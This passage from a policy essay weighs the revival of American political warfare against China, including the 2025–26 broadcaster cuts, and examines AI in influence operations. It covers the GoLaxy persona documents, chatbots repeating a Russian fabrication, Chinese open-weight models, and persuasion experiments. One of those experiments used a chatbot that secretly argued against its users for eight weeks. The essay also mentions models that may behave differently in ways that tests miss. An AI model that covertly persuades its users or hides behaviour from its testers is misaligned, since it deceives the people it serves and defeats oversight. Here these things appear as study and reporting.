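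These texts are good evidence of Chinese officers' aims but poor evidence of their capabilities. Hoffman calls the literature diffuse and cites Taiwanese research that found Beijing's campaigns against the island had not been very effective. China's conduct sometimes undermines its messages. Gershaneck and Chan note that the crackdown in Hong Kong made Taiwanese people more sceptical of Beijing's promises. The US National Defense University's NDU Press likewise observed in a 2025 review of the book *Winning Without Fighting* that Russia's and China's authoritarian habits drive them to excess and often alienate clients and neighbours.

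### How Beijing sees American efforts

Beijing says the United States is the one interfering. Gershaneck and Chan, both critics of Beijing, report that Xi and other senior officials routinely say in speeches that Taiwanese separatists are "relying on foreign powers to seek independence", that Washington is "using Taiwan to control China", and that reunification is a historical process nobody can reverse. China has also blamed the United States for the 2019 Hong Kong protests. *The Evolution of America's Strategic Architecture* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes American strategy from Colin Powell to Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, as consistently "the pursuit of stability through control". On this view, what Americans call Chinese political warfare over Taiwan is a defence against foreign meddling in a domestic matter.

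American history gives Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. The United States secretly funded parties in a friendly country's election, and Kennan's staff proposed helping underground movements in hostile countries. That does not show that Americans organised the protests in Hong Kong, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan ignores the wishes of the people who live there. Still, a Chinese official could support Beijing's account by quoting Maxwell, who wants the United States to "take the offensive in the gray zone". Armstrong observes that an American public programme that looks dull and harmless in Paris could accurately be seen as political warfare in Beijing, even with the same script.

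### Is "cognitive warfare" a better term?

Hoffman had earlier objected to the word "warfare" in Kennan's term. In his 2025 article he defended the term "cognitive warfare", though he admitted that he was less keen on the second word. He defines it as the use of tailored messages and nonviolent methods on a country's decision-makers or population "to gain a positional advantage in the cognitive domain", or to achieve political, military and informational outcomes. He prefers "cognitive" to "information" or "influence". He also prefers it to "psychological", because it is narrower and focuses on the target and the desired effect.

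Armstrong's reply focuses on the "or" in that definition. He argues that an advantage in what people think is worth having only if it changes what they do, so he asks what the advantage is for. He gives the example of a bomb-maker captured in Kandahar, Afghanistan, whose good opinion of the United States had not stopped him from making bombs. The man said he was making them to earn enough money to move his family there.

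Armstrong also points out that Hoffman's definition omits economic outcomes, and he doubts that new technology justifies a new name. In 1898 the president of Harvard had already warned that the telegraph, the telephone and twice-daily newspapers had made the American population more "inflammable". Apart from the technology, Armstrong sees nothing in the Chinese concept that American writers of the 1950s and 1960s did not already call political warfare.

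Armstrong is right about the definition, but "political warfare" is too broad a term for one of the things Hoffman describes. Some of the Chinese writers he quotes are interested in confusing enemy commanders during a battle, so that they misread the situation and decide too slowly. A military planner could use a separate term for this, but that term would not help much in deciding how to combine aid, diplomacy and broadcasting, because it leaves most of them out.

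Armstrong doubts that better words would change policy. He thinks presidents and legislators have neglected the subject because they do not consider it relevant to international affairs.

### What Washington has done since 2025

The government's actions in 2025 and 2026 lend Armstrong some support. While the advocates were calling for new institutions, the Trump administration closed or shrank existing ones. A syndicated column carried by ArcaMax in about April 2025 listed the elimination of the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda, and deep cuts to foreign aid, Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, among other losses. By November Hoffman was writing that the government had closed intelligence and law enforcement units that worked against foreign influence campaigns. Armstrong added that these units had only ever been defensive.

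Voice of America's troubles began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 14 March 2025, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, compiled by the station's campaigners at SaveVOA. Courts have since reversed much of what followed. On 10 November 2026, a federal appeals court found that Kari Lake, a Trump ally running the station's parent agency, had acted unlawfully in trying to dismiss the station's director, Michael Abramowitz (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*). Earlier that year, a judge had reversed the firing of more than 1,000 journalists and voided the appointment of the agency's interim chief, according to Democracy Now!'s report on the appeals court ruling (2026). Abramowitz said after the November ruling that the government no longer had any reason to keep him from doing his job, so he had not yet returned to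 work.

Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which descends from stations the CIA once secretly funded, spent much of 2025 suing the US government for money Congress had approved. The administration was withholding $75 million when the European Union provided emergency funds, according to WBHM's *Trump tried to shutter Radio Free Europe*. Court rulings released some of the money month by month. RFE/RL put its weekly audience at the time at nearly 50 million people in 23 countries.

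Congress resisted the closures. In November 2025, House members Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, and Young Kim, a Republican, wrote a letter asking for full funding for Radio Free Asia, arguing that the United States needed the station to compete with Chinese propaganda (Krishnamoorthi and Kim, 2025). In January 2026, both chambers passed a spending package with $643 million for the broadcasters, despite Trump's earlier efforts to shut their parent agency (Fox News, *USAGM's Kari Lake reveals how agency sprang to action after Maduro operation*).

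OpenOMB's *International Broadcasting Operations*, a record of how the White House budget office released that money, shows a revision that raised Radio Free Europe's allocation from about $64 million to $112.5 million. The revision also cut the general sums for the second half of the budget year from about $186 million to about $51 million, which probably left much less for the stations the government runs itself, including Voice of America. So by late 2026 Radio Free Europe had its money back, while Voice of America had won in court but remained in a weak position.

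Maxwell's December 2025 essay criticises that year's National Security Strategy for mentioning propaganda and influence operations only in passing. The essay does not mention the cuts at Voice of America, though these would have left a new coordinating body with less to coordinate. Four months later, Maxwell named Voice of America as a model of political warfare.

### Objections to a revival

Armstrong asks why Americans are trying to model their efforts on those of their adversaries. He favours political warfare and objects only to imitating adversaries, but his question also applies to political warfare in general. An open society that adopts the methods of a one-party state may damage what it wants to defend. Kennan came to a similar view of secret operations.

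Lee replies that the United States and its allies would not use disinformation or deception, but would spread accurate information through journalists and others who were free to ignore it. This is a real difference from Chinese practice, and it has the practical advantage that Washington could not be caught lying. But a rule against deception would also have to forbid hiding the sponsor, as Radio Free Europe once did.

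Another answer to the objection is defensive. *Winning Without Fighting*, a 2024 book that Small Wars Journal compares with Maxwell's essay, treats resilience as a "fifth pillar" of national power. A population that is hard to mislead weakens an opponent's campaign without copying it. Gershaneck and Chan's recommendations to the Pentagon are similarly cautious. They propose courses on how adversaries use political warfare, war games that include it, and exchanges with allies such as Taiwan that have long experience of resisting it. They also warn against believing an opponent's propaganda about its own strength, as Western analysts did with the Russian army before 2022. The same warning could apply to advocates who describe Chinese influence as almost irresistible.

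Another objection is that calling diplomacy war changes how officials behave towards countries that are not enemies. Lee responds that the operations would target China and merely take place in other countries. He calls this proxy warfare, and sees no ethical tension with ordinary diplomacy because the American narratives would be truer and would encourage leaders to serve their own people. Washington could have described its 1948 campaign in Italy in much the same way. But Lee wants to shape the thinking of elites in third countries, and he speaks of achieving "psychological and cognitive dominance" there.

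Maxwell gives a better answer, though it doesn't fit well with Lee's. He calls allies "co-authors" and says political warfare fails when it treats them as audiences. If a partner government helps set the aims and knows what Washington is doing, most of the objection no longer applies, but there is also much less reason to call the work warfare.

Oversight is the hardest problem. Maxwell says that political warfare is disciplined statecraft, and that people who think it unsuited to a country of laws are confusing "abuse with use". This answers the charge that it must be lawless but does not explain who would enforce the discipline. Lee is more specific, proposing that political leaders agree the narratives and ethical rules and that teams on the ground then act without seeking approval for each message. He admits that the teams would make mistakes, but argues that distant superiors do too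 and that slow approval would leave China unopposed.

That trade-off is reasonable for a factual post about a bridge or a naval visit, but it becomes a poor one as the work becomes more secret, because superiors cannot correct errors they never hear about. The officials who set up OPC also agreed that it needed flexibility, and its supervisors soon lost track of what it was doing.

Armstrong doubts that a new organisation would solve this or much else. In *Nickel and DIMEd* he argues that redrawing the organisation chart only moves the boundaries between departments, and that without direction from the top a new agency would soon pursue its own interests. Maxwell could reply that his central body is meant to supply that direction. But it could do so only if a president were willing to back it against the departments, and such a president could start with existing institutions.

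Open institutions are easier to supervise than secret ones. Congress votes on the broadcasters' budgets in public, anyone can check how the White House releases the money, and judges could rule on the dismissals at Voice of America. These safeguards suit the overt part of Kennan's definition, but they would be much harder to apply to Maxwell's proposed service. As a successor to the Office of Strategic Services, it would support resistance abroad and would have to do some of that work in secret.

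## What has AI changed in influence operations?

An online propaganda campaign used to need a large staff. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that in 2016 Russia relied on troll farms, where dozens or hundreds of people wrote fake posts, sometimes in poor English. A language model can now do most of that writing. Some researchers believe China is also using AI personas to approach people one at a time. In October 2026, popular chatbots repeated a Russia-linked fabrication when asked about it. It is now certain that propagandists use AI to produce their material, but much less clear how well the personas work or whether any of this changes what people think.

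### Cheaper production

AI companies have the best evidence of how influence operations use AI because they can read what operators type into their products. In June 2025, OpenAI's researchers told reporters that Chinese propagandists were using ChatGPT to write social media posts, and then performance reviews describing that work for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts that the company banned a year later.

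The operators in one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments that sounded like ordinary Americans blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on a genuine story in a regional newspaper, and posted this material on X beside links to real news. The other group asked for cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that they should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. It also asked for comments in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

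OpenAI has a stake in the matter because it depends on data centres and because accounts linked to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Its reasons for suspecting China are sensible (the language, the VPNs used to get round its block on Chinese users, and the work reports that operators uploaded), but outsiders can't inspect the prompts. Many Americans also worry about electricity bills without any foreign influence, and OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate.

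These cases show that AI was used, but how much money or labour it saved has to be inferred. Mareike Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study of Chinese contractors, points out that these firms are short of staff with good foreign languages, a gap that language models can help to fill. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) is a less convincing attempt to detect the change statistically. It compares posts on X from presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. Original posts rose from 59 to 93 percent of the total, and posts on the same theme shared far fewer words, which Cho and Yoon consider consistent with generative AI. But the 2016 posts came from known Russian trolls and the 2024 posts from a general collection of election tweets, so the results may only show that trolls write differently from other users.

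The fear is that easily generated text will drown out genuine discussion. Ohlberg notes that even simple bot networks can act as censors by flooding a forum at a sensitive moment or reporting a critic's posts in bulk, neither of which requires persuading anyone.

### GoLaxy and the AI personas

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, a former government technologist, received a link to 399 pages of documents in Chinese. He first thought they were spam, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. A disgruntled employee apparently leaked them. Goldstein took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, and the university released the archive as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the files are undated, and the dated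 ones are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

GoLaxy calls its system the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has analysed how it is supposed to work, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the analysis. The software first collects political news and social media posts and measures which subjects are gaining attention. The New York Times reports that it collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat, along with four million posts from X.

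GoPro then picks out people to target. GoLaxy says it filtered 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. GoPro builds profiles of its targets from the collected posts, and AI tools write material in a style that suits them. Finally, a central dashboard publishes the material through hundreds of fake accounts that comment and repost as a person would. Benson told The Record that he was most struck by the "adaptability of the personas", meaning their ability to engage with people and adjust.

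This description comes from a pitch, apparently to senior figures in the Academy. Elsewhere in the files, the company admitted that it had trouble creating convincing fake accounts in bulk without the platforms noticing. It therefore adopted a rule of "one person, one device, one account cluster", with foreign phone numbers and carefully managed internet addresses. Ohlberg observes that these precautions make the accounts harder to detect but also harder to multiply. They therefore require some of the labour that AI was meant to save.

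The operations described in the files are less impressive. GoLaxy spread posts in Hong Kong playing down opposition to the 2020 national security law, according to The New York Times. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, with no visible result. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, it tracked 634,448 items of online content in about a week and recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposed, kept power but in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether the Chinese effort contributed.

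The newspaper could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had automatically written or distributed any propaganda. The Hong Kong campaign also took place about two years before ChatGPT appeared, so its accounts were almost certainly not AI personas of the kind Goldstein and Benson describe.

For Taiwan, the files include profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident. They also contain a plan for at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. The company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them, which helped with the attribution.

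GoLaxy's material on Americans consists of profiles. The New York Times reports that the company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and that it tracked more than 2,000 public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers. The Online Citizen describes a database covering all members of the 117th Congress and 5,000 journalists. These could be two different documents, or somebody may have misread the number 117. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States. A list of American politicians and their views on China could be preparation for one, but any embassy would keep a similar list.

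GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and called itself "a purely independent commercial enterprise". It said its products relied mainly on open-source data. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its government security work from its website. Former officials also said American spy agencies had confirmed its ties to Chinese intelligence. A Chinese embassy spokesman quoted by Defense One (2025) said China was building an AI governance system that balanced development and security.

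Ohlberg's study makes GoLaxy look less exceptional. In 2016 Beijing ordered government bodies at every level to respond promptly to public anger online, and hospitals, courts and tax bureaus have since bought software to watch for complaints. Many companies compete for this business, and some have expanded to foreign platforms. Most of their products help managers assign tasks to human commenters and check their output. Fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing. These findings are reassuring about any one company's abilities, but they also mean sanctions on GoLaxy would leave many other suppliers.

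In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations", referring to subtle, AI-written propaganda that slips into everyday conversation. The files support the claim that GoLaxy ran fake accounts, but they show only an ambition, and perhaps a prototype, for personas that study an individual and adapt to that person.

### Chatbots that repeat propaganda

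On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos.

The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, recounts the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

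Brandt attributes the failure to a data void. When a claim is new, no reliable outlet has examined it yet, so a chatbot's search mainly finds material from the people spreading it. She argues that the chatbots then gave the story the authority "of an answer rather than a post". This is a plausible inference, but NewsGuard tested only what the chatbots would say if asked, and Brandt doesn't say how many voters asked. The only measured audience is the video's 850,000 views on X, which it got without a chatbot's help.

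Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at the chatbots. Search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few others had written about. The larger fear is that governments will deliberately fill the web with material for AI models to absorb, and the Talarico case shows that such material could appear in chatbots' answers, at least for a few hours.

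### Are open-weight models an influence operation?

Goldstein and Benson made a much broader claim in October 2026, about China's open-weight models. "China is about to run the largest influence operation in history," they wrote in The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation*, adding, "The world will download it." Anyone with enough computing power can run and modify these models.

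Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), their built-in censorship has not stopped them from competing abroad. Suppose a school in Kenya buys a homework assistant that a local company built on a Chinese model. If the model avoids certain questions about Taiwan, the assistant may too, and the pupils may not know why.

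The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) supports part of the argument. In a joint report that November, it called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital. But it said the aim was to "expand global dependence", and compared the models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei once sold to rural American carriers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, draws the same comparison. China gives the model away, sells the products around it and profits from the customer's dependence. Kennan's definition of political warfare would cover this, since it included economic measures, but an influence operation is narrower. It is an organised effort to change what a foreign audience believes or does.

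The best reply to Goldstein and Benson is that a government has less control over a model others have downloaded than over its own radio station. It can decide what the station broadcasts tomorrow, but once a company in Nairobi has downloaded a Chinese model, Beijing cannot rewrite the model's answers before an election or order it to drop a subject. The company can also retrain the model to remove the censorship. Customers also have ordinary reasons for choosing these models, and the committee itself found that cost, customisation and performance were driving adoption.

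Beijing's intentions are also uncertain. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi praised open source in a speech that July but also demanded "security and controllability", and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Chinese state media present the American warnings as an attempt to scare customers away from a competitor. Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, complain in the Global Times that American politicians and technology executives keep attaching words like "security" and "ideology" to Chinese models. American AI companies do have a commercial interest in such warnings, and Chinese companies have one in dismissing them.

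The reply does not fully resolve the problem, because many customers will never retrain the model and a slant can persist without anyone directing it. The House committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. These are good reasons to test the models for political bias before putting them in schools or government offices. But calling their release an influence operation requires evidence that Beijing releases them to change foreign opinion, which market share and censorship do not establish.

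Open-weight models have a more immediate use in conventional operations. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasised running Chinese models on local machines. American AI companies cannot see the prompts of operators who work this way.

### Reach and effect

People have to receive a message before it can persuade them, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Reach is the number of people in the intended audience who see the message, and effect is what they then think or do differently.

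The Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had very little reach. Most of the posts it found drew little or no visible engagement, and the company placed the activity in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread. But the sample includes only operations that were caught, so operators who used local models or hid their accounts better would not be in it.

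Experiments can measure persuasive effect because the researchers recruit the audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

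| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which helps anyone spreading disinformation.

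In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

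Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a test closer to covert influence. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point effect depends on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did.

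Neither experiment measures a real foreign campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold a conversation that a stranger's fake account would struggle to start. Velez and colleagues gave participants a chatbot to use for eight weeks, whereas GoLaxy struggled even to create fake personas on platforms such as Facebook. A real campaign would also face platform moderators, opponents who answer back and an audience free to scroll past. But it could repeat its messages for years, concentrate on a small group such as legislators or soldiers, or try to silence critics, none of which the experiments tested.

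*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the impressive laboratory results on AI persuasion have not appeared in the real world. The record of exposed operations fits this view. If AI propaganda were moving foreign electorates by 10 or 20 points, somebody would probably have noticed. A shift of 1 point would be much harder to detect, though it could still decide a close election.

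The covert chatbot experiment bears most directly on Goldstein and Benson's fear about open-weight models, because it tested an assistant that secretly took a side while people used it for eight weeks. The effect was small, at one point, even though the chatbot was actively arguing. A model that merely refuses to discuss Taiwan might change users' minds less, but it could keep a student from learning that there is a dispute. An opinion survey on economic policy would not detect that.
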